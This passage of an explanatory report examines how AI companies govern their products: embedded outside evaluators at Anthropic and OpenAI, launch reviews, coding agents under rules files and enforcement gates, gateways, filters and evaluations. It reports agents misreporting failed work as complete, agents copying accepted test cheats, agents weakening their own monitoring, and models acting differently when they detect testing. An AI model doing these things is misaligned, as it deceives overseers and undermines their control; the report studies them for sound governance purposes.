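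The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy, committing his company to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Such evaluators could find out whether a company had waived its own rules, which customers and most auditors can't do.

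Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to IT之家, METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees. The arrangement therefore avoids the main conflict of interest in SOC 2, where the audited company pays the auditor.

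Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions. The company says these are limited to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

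In August, METR began working inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

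METR could publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the one in the October announcement. The study began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that there are gaps.

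A company's formal rights poorly predict how much it will remove from a review. An earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took place under worse terms, since Anthropic could redact anything or stop publication altogether. Yet Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report. The later team had much more access, so it could report much more that a competitor would want to know. Wider access may therefore make a review's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

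The British Parliament ran into this problem within weeks. METR's report prompted the chair of a House of Commons committee to write to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November, but it gave the committee no means of getting answers. The company's reply, White's *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the full report or the missing evidence, which Anthropic considered commercially sensitive and useful to other AI developers. It accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off.

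OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce notes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

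| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first large study | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
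| Further limit on publishing | May not reveal the redacted information when commenting on it | Needs confirmation for what employees say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The rule on employees' statements is especially relevant to launch reviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a safety warning in an unrecorded meeting. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence about whether its managers follow the rules.

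Transluce will test at least one internal model, but it can publish results only about released models. This leaves another gap, because a company can use a powerful model for its own research or software long before selling it, and that use can also cause harm. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions there. Reporting to the committee may prove more useful than publication, because directors can question executives about evidence that readers never see.

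OpenAI also controls what the assessors examine. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted his team's entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers were concerned Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The pilot had months left, and the two sides could still agree on a wider scope. But one of Apollo's tasks was to find out whether models had tried to undermine control during internal use, and it can't determine that from training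 records alone.

Researchers had already complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If so, OpenAI kept its Accord pledge with a programme that breaks Altman's promise, which is easy to do when the pledge leaves the details open.

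Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

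His point about authority is stronger. Social ties might bias METR's judgement, but it did publicly disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclose the heavy redactions. A bank can't refuse access to an examiner, who has the government's backing. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission for access, which gives it a reason to avoid disputes over anything except a serious problem. Legislators could remove this weakness by giving approved assessors a right of access, as they do for bank examiners.

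Assessors would still need something definite to check. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because companies seldom make precise claims about risk that an outsider could prove false, and because training may teach models to do well on safety tests without making them safe. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Apollo's agreement partly meets these needs by naming four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. Assessors could apply the same approach to launch decisions by checking a specific claim, such as "no model went to customers while a reviewer's objection was unresolved". A single dated email could disprove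 that claim, whereas "the company releases models responsibly" is almost impossible to disprove.

### The case for a lighter review

Every binding review causes some delay, and most of the products it delays are safe. In the invented example, holding back updates whenever testers had doubts delayed 13.5 sound updates for every 6 faulty ones. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each combined many smaller changes. If every small change needed a full review, improvements, including those to safety, would take longer to reach users.

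Too many reviews can also turn approval into a routine. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year. If ten reviewers, each working 200 days a year, shared that many equally, they would have less than a day for each product. If they instead spent four days on each of the riskiest 250, they would still have nearly half a day for each of the others. The lighter reviews would catch less, but the company would properly examine the products where a mistake could do the most damage. Reviewers who approve almost everything may also stop expecting to find problems, and teams soon learn which answers get a form through. Ali warns in Stanford HAI that a team may tick off the steps it is willing to take and ignore those that require serious thought.

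Strict rules for certain categories of launch give teams a reason to put their product in another category. If a "major" update waits ten days for review and a "minor" one doesn't wait at all, a team can describe its work as minor or split a large change into five small ones. Splitting would be particularly dangerous with a model like GPT-4o, where changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the fault together. OpenAI did test the combined version, and nothing suggests that anyone mislabelled it. But the company expected a fairly subtle update, didn't announce it in advance, and later concluded that no launch is really small. A company can discourage splitting by counting all the changes since the last full review and by fully reviewing a random selection of "minor" releases.

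When harm is easy to reverse, releasing a product gradually may work better than a long review. OpenAI detected the sycophancy within two days of full release and had removed the faulty version by about Tuesday. If it had released the model to only 1 per cent of users for those two days, it could have learnt much the same thing while exposing far fewer people, provided it examined their conversations as well as their ratings. Its A/B test was already a small release of this kind, but it failed to catch the problem because the company measured whether people liked the model.

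A gradual release protects much less against irreversible harms. An agent can leak a company's files on its first day with its first customer, and withdrawing the agent doesn't undo the leak. For products like that, a reviewer with the power to block the launch is worth a few weeks' delay.

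## What changes when AI agents write and run the code?

AI now writes most of the new code at some leading companies. In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in April 2026. Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

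Other companies report lower shares of AI-written code. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* gives an average of estimates by developers at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. A survey described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) found 42 per cent for 2025, but it also counted code that AI had "significantly assisted". Use can vary inside a company too. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company's average nearer 50 per cent at a time when some teams had already reached about 90.

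A mandate has to reach the agent as well as the engineer, because an engineer who knows that every chatbot needs a log may still ask an agent for a chatbot in one sentence and never look at the code where the log should be.

Reviewers also face far more code. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' work, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. Counting lines of code exaggerates the increase, because agents can be wordy, but data from ordinary companies also suggest a bottleneck in review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

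### Instructions in a file

The simplest way to instruct an agent is through a text file in the project, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2 per cent of the projects with such instructions. Most of the rules concern code style, building the software and how the agent should work. An earlier survey of 2,300 of these files found that only 14.5 per cent covered security.

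Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured whether agents follow the rules. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 code changes that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made under them in 268 projects. A language model wrote a small program to check each rule against the changes it applied to. Agents always followed 54.4 per cent of the 2,053 rules that could be checked and never followed 37.3 per cent.

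Half of these rules had three or fewer relevant changes, so some all-or-nothing results are due to chance. But among rules with at least five relevant changes, agents still followed 86 per cent either always or never. If agents had followed every rule at random 60 per cent of the time, that share would have been at most 9 per cent. A governance team that checks a few rules and finds that agents follow them has therefore learnt little about the others.

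The 37.3 per cent figure is uncertain because some of the checking programs were faulty. Of the 94 that the researchers inspected, only 71 per cent worked correctly. A common mistake was to treat an example in the rule as a literal requirement, which makes a compliant agent look disobedient. Other programs passed changes that had nothing to do with the rule, which makes a disobedient agent look compliant. Voria and colleagues call their figure for non-compliance a minimum, but these errors mean it could be too high or too low.

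On average, agents followed testing rules 49 per cent of the time and rules about how to write the code 64 per cent of the time. That is a bad sign for AI mandates, many of which ask for tests. Only 18 security rules could be checked, too few to say much. Most of the files' contents could not be checked at all. For example, an instruction to run a test before saving a change is clear, but the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent obeyed.

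Where a company puts the rule also matters. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on open-source projects that restrict AI contributions. Agents opened the projects' rule documents, other than the file that loads automatically, in only 3.5 per cent of runs. Some projects told agents to refuse the work or hand it to a person, but no agent did so without extra help. A mandate on the company intranet will probably be no more effective unless someone copies it into the agent's instructions.

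### Asking an agent for secure code

A direct request for security helps agents, as it helped the human developers in the password experiments. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) used two agentic coding tools to build 400 web applications. Adding one fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced reported security problems by about a third, and the effect was similar for both tools and for simple and complex applications. Most of the problems remained, however. The request also left the tools to choose which outside packages to install for the security features, and flaws in those packages don't show up in the code the agent wrote.

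*When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) tested AI-written browser extensions and found that explicit security requirements led to safer code, but longer descriptions of how the features should work made most models' code more vulnerable. A product team that writes a careful specification but leaves out security may get less secure code than a team that writes a short specification.

Agents rarely look for security guidance themselves. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared agents that explore a codebase freely with simpler methods that give the model selected extracts. The agents wrote working code more often, by 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points, but their code was no more secure. Only 9 per cent of their searches mentioned a security concept, and they found the relevant safeguard in about a third of runs. Where the codebase contained an insecure example, they saw it in 43 to 51 per cent of runs. Those runs produced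 working but exploitable code more often (62 per cent against 48), though part of that gap may reflect harder tasks, since the study did not randomly assign which agents saw the example.

An agent that finds the safeguard may still not use it. When the researchers supplied security-related context, cases of an unused or misused safeguard rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100 attempts. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar commercial research by the company DesignVerse, which found that agents without special management used a firm's existing code less than 60 per cent of the time on older systems. If an agent writes its own content filter when the company already has a tested one, the company loses the benefit of a shared platform. A build that rejects homemade filters would prevent this, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

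### A rules file and a gate

A limit on an agent can be written as an instruction or enforced by the build or permission system. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested both. Four agents worked on small web projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. Three of the agents also faced temptations, such as an address marked "do not use", a destructive administrator command and an instruction planted in the project's content. A gate, which was a simple filter with no AI in it, blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service.

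The agents rarely tried to cross these lines. They did so in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Dhuri can't say whether the rules file would have prevented those, because a setup mistake left the gate on in every run with the file that could have tested this.

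The rules file unexpectedly lowered one agent's test scores. One rule required agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which on these tasks conflicted with another rule to do exactly what the task specified. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode put the task first, and their scores barely fell. Codex CLI, running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete when it had failed more than half of those tests, although it had passed the tests it wrote itself. The 11 steps come from only four projects, but they illustrate why an agent's own report is poor evidence of compliance, and how two reasonable mandates can interfere when nobody has said which comes first.

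| | Instruction in a project file | Limit enforced by the build or permissions |
|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Anything a person can describe, including judgements | Only what software can recognise |
| If the agent doesn't comply | The change goes ahead | The build or the request fails |
| Typical failure | The agent overlooks the rule, or two rules conflict | The forbidden action takes a form that the limit doesn't cover |
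| Cost of adding a rule | A sentence | Engineering work, and some blocked work that was harmless |

The more actions agents take, the greater the advantage of enforcing a rule rather than relying on them to follow it. If a rule applies to 100,000 of their actions a day and they follow it 99.9 per cent of the time, they still break it 100 times a day. But agents must not be able to change or disable the controls that enforce the rule. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

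### How one accepted shortcut spreads

Agents also learn from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

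The 20,111 agents are separate sessions with six models, and an agent is counted again for each round it played. About 16,000 of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which produced all the results below.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
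| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, followed by the same warning | 20% |

The 94 and 4 per cent come from teams in which the cheats arose naturally. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have produced both more accepted cheats and more copying. Vaid addressed this by planting the cheat in later experiments, and 96 per cent of agents still copied it when the record marked it as accepted. In other models, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

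The experiments suggest another source of uneven adoption within a company. Two product teams could use the same agent and rules file but get different results because one team's codebase contains a shortcut that somebody once approved. Agents can also copy a shortcut labeled as rejected if it stays where they can read it, because the code still shows how to pass the test. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted, and thinks researchers should find out whether deleting rejected shortcuts stops the copying.

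The experiments don't show that rules inside a company weaken over time. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32), but when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The models hadn't changed, so a bad example seems to matter mainly while agents can see it, though code in a real company can stay visible for years.

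The task also made cheating unusually tempting, because an honest agent could not pass. A team that has to install a content filter can normally just install it. The closest real case is a mandate that a product can't satisfy, such as a required test that doesn't fit the product. The team should then request an exception. If the company's process lets an agent only pass or fail, it creates the same temptation to cheat.

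Warnings worked well when they came early. When one teammate cheated and the cheat was not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Nobody has tested whether a good example, such as a well-built safeguard in a neighbouring product, spreads as readily as a bad one.

### Adding a human signature

Some companies have responded to AI-related failures by requiring more people to approve changes. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference. Amazon replied that AI-written code caused none of the incidents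 and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice from an outdated internal page.

According to NDTV, Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. Both accounts could be true if the rule depends on the system and not on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Such a rule would also be more sensible, because once AI writes most of the code, a special check for AI-written changes applies to nearly every change and gives engineers a reason to understate how much the agent wrote.

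According to The Stack, Amazon's cloud division made a similar change after an outage in one of its services. It required peer review for access to live systems but denied that an AI agent was to blame for the outage. Neither part of Amazon has published incident rates from before and after the new reviews, and no other company appears to have measured the effect of requiring human sign-off on AI-written changes.

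In the earlier code-review experiment, 21 per cent of reviewers with no security instruction found the weak password protection, compared with 61 per cent of those asked to focus on security. At the lower rate, at least one of two reviewers working independently would find it 38 per cent of the time. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than asking the first to focus on security, and it doubles the load on people who already have too much to read.

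Companies can have AI do some of that reading. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks changes before they enter the codebase, according to AI Brief (2026). In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result on one narrow kind of fault. Such a reviewer would be less useful for catching a missing risk assessment, or a fault that the reviewing model and the writing model both tend to overlook.

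### Could agents make compliance more even?

There is a good case that agents could make mandates easier to adopt. Much of the work product teams put off is tedious rather than difficult, such as adding the same log to 40 old services or replacing a banned command in thousands of files. Google says agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. If agents could cut a year-long clean-up of old web code, like the Google example described earlier, to a couple of months, a governance team could reasonably ask every product team to do it.

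Companies can also give every team's agents the same instruction. The security paragraph in the 400-application experiment helped simple and complex projects about equally, whereas the work of the freelancers who received one security instruction ranged from good practice to almost no protection. Repeated paperwork doesn't make an agent less willing to fill in forms, but the engineer directing it still has a deadline and can tell it to skip them. Teams that choose different agents may get different results. In Voria and colleagues' data, Copilot followed its rules 66 per cent of the time on average and Claude Code 52 per cent, although they worked on different projects under different rules.

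Agents can help with checking as well. The language model that Voria and colleagues used produced an accepted checking program for 63 per cent of the rules that leave a visible trace. If 71 per cent of those programs are right, a company would get a correct automatic check for about 45 per cent of such rules with little effort, but it would have to review the programs to find out which were right. Security rules were among the hardest, and the model produced accepted programs for fewer than half of them.

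Reducing the engineering work doesn't remove the other reasons for skipping a safeguard. In the earlier worked example, complying had a benefit of 13 and a cost of 25, made up of 5 for engineering and 20 for a ten-day delay. If an agent cuts the engineering cost to 1, the total is 21, and the team still skips the safeguard. It would comply only if the delay fell below six days. If the extra code lengthens the review queue to 15 days instead, the total rises to 31, and the team has less reason to comply than before it had the agent. The agent also makes the form easier to fake, because it can write a convincing risk assessment for a test that nobody ran.

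## How should a company match the method to the safeguard, and check that it works?

How a company should get teams to adopt a safeguard depends largely on whether the requirement is precise enough that two engineers would agree on whether a product meets it, whether software can check it, and whether one team can build it for everybody. A safeguard that meets all three conditions should be a platform default. If software can check the result but each product needs its own version, the company can add a test to the release process. If only a person can tell whether a product meets the requirement, the company needs a reviewer. Audits examine too few systems to replace any of these methods, but they are a good way to find out whether the methods are working.

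| Safeguard | Can someone state it exactly? | Can software check it? | Can one team build it for all? | Best main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging of model use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Default, with an audit for missing entries |
| Access limits for agents | Yes, after someone decides what the agent needs | Yes | The enforcement, but not each agent's permissions | Default of no access, with a reviewer for risky requests |
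| Output filters | Partly | Yes, with errors | Mostly, though products need different settings | Default, with a test at release |
| Pre-release evaluations | The pass mark, but not "safe behaviour" | It can run the test, but not judge whether the test is a good one | The tools, but not every test | Test at release, with a reviewer for the test itself |
| Assessments of likely harm | No | Only whether the document exists | The form and the advice | Reviewer's judgement |

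These answers come from how each safeguard works, not from experiments comparing the methods.

### Logs and access limits

Logging is the easiest of the five to make a default, because most AI features reach a model over the network and a company can route their requests through one gateway. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing, food delivery and payments company, has run such a gateway since 2023. A product's code calls the gateway as if it were the model provider. The gateway checks the product's internal key, swaps it for the provider's key and passes the request on. Product teams don't have to write any logging code, because the gateway also stores the full request and response, with the model's name and the amount of use. Staff can then search these records for attacks or breaches of data policy.

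By August 2026, one gateway handled every model call at Grab, and more than 500 services ran on the company's shared framework for agents, according to *Part 1*, the first article in Grab's series on its agent platform. Grab's engineers had originally built the infrastructure for one internal support bot. They kept extending it because every team that tried to release an agent ran into the same problems. The gateway also spares teams from having to arrange accounts and capacity with each provider, which gave them reasons to use it apart from governance. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) describes similar routing for its own staff's AI coding tools, with 20 million requests through one gateway. Cloudflare sells that gateway, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

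A gateway log can still have gaps. It contains what a product sent to the model and what came back, but not necessarily what an agent did next, such as deleting a file. A team with its own account at a provider bypasses the log. An auditor can check for missing entries by comparing the log with the provider's bill. If the company paid for a million requests and the log contains 970,000, someone needs to find the other 30,000. The auditor can also make a few distinctive requests and look for them in the log. This check might have exposed the fault in Copilot's audit records. Because the log collects customers' private text in one place, it needs strict access limits.

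Limits on an agent's access are nearly as easy to enforce, once someone has decided what they should be. Google gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. Its developers could add "Never refund more than the order total" to its instructions. But an attacker's hidden text might override that sentence, a colleague might alter it while adjusting the instructions, and a new version of the model might respond to it differently. If the payment system itself rejects any refund larger than the order total, the limit holds whatever the model does. This caps the loss on each order, but it won't stop the agent from refunding the full price to a customer who lied about a missing parcel, because deciding who deserves a refund still takes judgement.

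Google already applies this design to people. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes "safe proxies", programs that stand between engineers and live systems. A proxy can check whether an action is safe, record it, require a second person's approval and slow down destructive actions. The same controls suit agents, and Microsoft has built some of them. Its runtime policies set out which agents may use which tools and data under what conditions, and administrators can block an agent. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed limits with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. It describes its framework as aspirational, so it is better evidence of Google's plans than of what works.

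Grab went further and built a separate platform, Palana, for autonomous agents. Grab's *Palana (Part 1)* says that an agent becomes "a workload that can act" once it can log in to other systems and use tools there. Engineers reached this view after building prototypes with OpenClaw and other agent frameworks, according to InfoQ's *Grab Builds Secure Agentic AI Workload Platform* (2026). Palana runs agents in isolation and places fixed limits around them because nobody can fully predict what the model will do.

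One team can build the system that enforces permissions, but each agent needs different ones. A sensible default is no access. Teams then have to request each permission, and a reviewer sees any request that involves money, customer data or irreversible actions. Teams in a hurry will ask for more than they need, so the company can check which permissions each agent used in the past month and withdraw the ones it didn't use.

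### Filters that make mistakes

A company can also put an output filter in the gateway, but Grab hadn't done so when it described its system in 2025. Teams whose services handled customers' text had to set up their own protections, though Grab planned to build some in later. All of the gateway's more than 300 use cases had logging as soon as they connected. A single figure for "compliance with AI safeguards" would have hidden the difference between logging and filtering.

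Filters are harder to standardise than logs because they can both miss harmful content and block harmless content. While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that the model could add children to pictures when the request didn't mention them, such as a request for people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, which also blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft considered this acceptable in order to protect children, but the same trade-off might be wrong for a medical product that has to discuss anatomy.

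A filter can block far more harmless outputs than harmful ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million outputs, it stops 950 harmful ones and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 per cent of the outputs it blocks are harmless. A stricter setting that catches 99 per cent of harmful outputs but wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless ones would stop 40 more harmful outputs and almost 20,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 500 for each additional harmful output stopped.

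Product teams will hear complaints when the filter blocks harmless requests, and may want to switch it off. The filter should therefore be on by default. Teams should be able to adjust its settings within limits, and need a recorded exception to go beyond them. At release, an automated test can send the product some requests that the filter should block and some that it should allow. Both kinds are needed because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests.

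### Evaluations and assessments of harm

Software can run an evaluation and stop a release that scores too low. Microsoft does this with Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on its websites. Automated tests check whether the answers are safe and supported by source material, and the teams halt deployment if the results fall short. A central team can supply the tools for such tests. For example, Microsoft's open-source ASSERT framework helps developers turn a written description of how a system should behave into repeatable tests.

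Someone still has to judge whether a test measures the right thing. Microsoft researchers have found significant flaws in common measures of red-teaming results, and in evaluations where one AI system grades another. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent on the choice of test and pass mark than on comparing scores, which software can do. The company also has to set the pass mark before the results arrive, or a team can set it just below its product's score.

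Assessments of likely harm depend most on people, because software can confirm that a team has filled in the box for "possible harms" but can't detect what the team has missed. When Microsoft built Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions, the team realised that users often leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped to evaluate it, as did members of the public.

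A company can't involve 250 clinicians in every feature, so it has to match the depth of review to the risk. Microsoft reserves its Sensitive Use reviews for systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Grab sorts projects by the key they need. Any employee can request an exploration key, which expires within days and works only in a test environment. More than 3,000 have done so. A key for a live product requires a short proposal and a checklist, which the platform team reviews. An AI governance task force also studies some cases more closely.

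With Microsoft's portal, a team that doesn't register never receives its list of requirements. Grab solves this problem by tying the review to the key, so a team that skips the review has no key for its live product. Uber used the same approach earlier, and its security engineers reviewed each use against the company's data-handling standard before granting access to its gateway, according to InfoQ (2024). A team can still get a key for a harmless feature and then use it for a risky one. A company can make this harder by issuing a separate key for each feature and questioning the team when a key's traffic changes sharply.

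### Where the comparison with secure coding fails

Google's Safe Coding nearly eliminated two kinds of web flaw because its tools enforce a rule that means the same thing in every application: text from an outsider must never run as code. Few harms from AI can be defined the same way in every application. "Take two tablets now" is useful from an app that reminds patients about a prescription but dangerous from a chatbot that knows nothing about the user, so a compiler can't label the sentence as safe advice without knowing who will read it.

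This may be why practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found the available tools too general for their products. The lessons of Safe Coding therefore apply best to logs, keys and permissions, and least well to the content of a model's answers.

AI products can also change even when nobody on the product team has edited them. Google's compiler checks every new version of a program, whereas an expert's assessment applies only to the version the expert saw. For an AI feature, the version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the documents it can search. At Grab, developers can switch models by changing one setting. Grab's gateway can also redirect a request to a similar model for which the company has reserved capacity, so the model a team evaluated may not be the one that answers a customer. A company can store the exact configuration with each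 evaluation and rerun the tests when any part of it changes.

A compiler check also covers every input the program could receive, while an evaluation covers only a sample. Before releasing MAI-Image-2, Microsoft staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They flagged a very small number as potentially harmful and judged those ambiguous, such as a picture of a clothed child crying with a toy. If none of 2,000 images is clearly harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent (3 ÷ 2,000, the 95 per cent confidence limit), or 1,500 harmful images in every million. This limit holds only if users ask for the same kinds of pictures as the testers did, and people trying to misuse the product will ask for different ones.

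The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. The models were more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt described it as hypothetical or without consequences. A test written that way could overstate how dangerous a model is in use, while a test that looks like a safety exam might understate it. Using real requests, with private details removed, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. So a team can pass every required evaluation and still leave its users no safer, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

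### Counting systems without relying on the teams

To calculate coverage, a company has to know how many systems need the safeguard. Many companies ask teams to register their systems, but the teams most likely to skip a safeguard are also likely to skip registration. A company can look for unregistered systems by checking which products call a model through its gateway, reviewing providers' bills, and searching its code for AI libraries.

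The company can also use two independent lists to estimate how many features are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose the register has 240 AI features and the gateway's records have 300, with 180 on both. The gateway has picked up 180 of the 240 registered features, or 75 per cent. If it has picked up 75 per cent of all features, the total is 300 ÷ 0.75, or 400. The two lists together name 360 different features, which leaves about 40 on neither list.

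The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a feature more likely to be on the other. But careful teams probably register their features and use the gateway, while careless ones do neither. If so, the overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate of 400 is too low. As an extra check, the company can open a random sample of products and look for AI features that are on neither list.

Teams can shrink the count by registering five features as one, running a new feature on an old feature's key, or hosting an open model on their own machines. The governance team should therefore define what counts as a feature, and someone other than the product team should do the counting. Managers may also lose interest in a complete inventory when they see it lower their coverage figure. For the first year, a company could praise teams for finding unregistered features instead of blaming them for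 the drop in coverage.

### Exceptions, planted faults and harm after release

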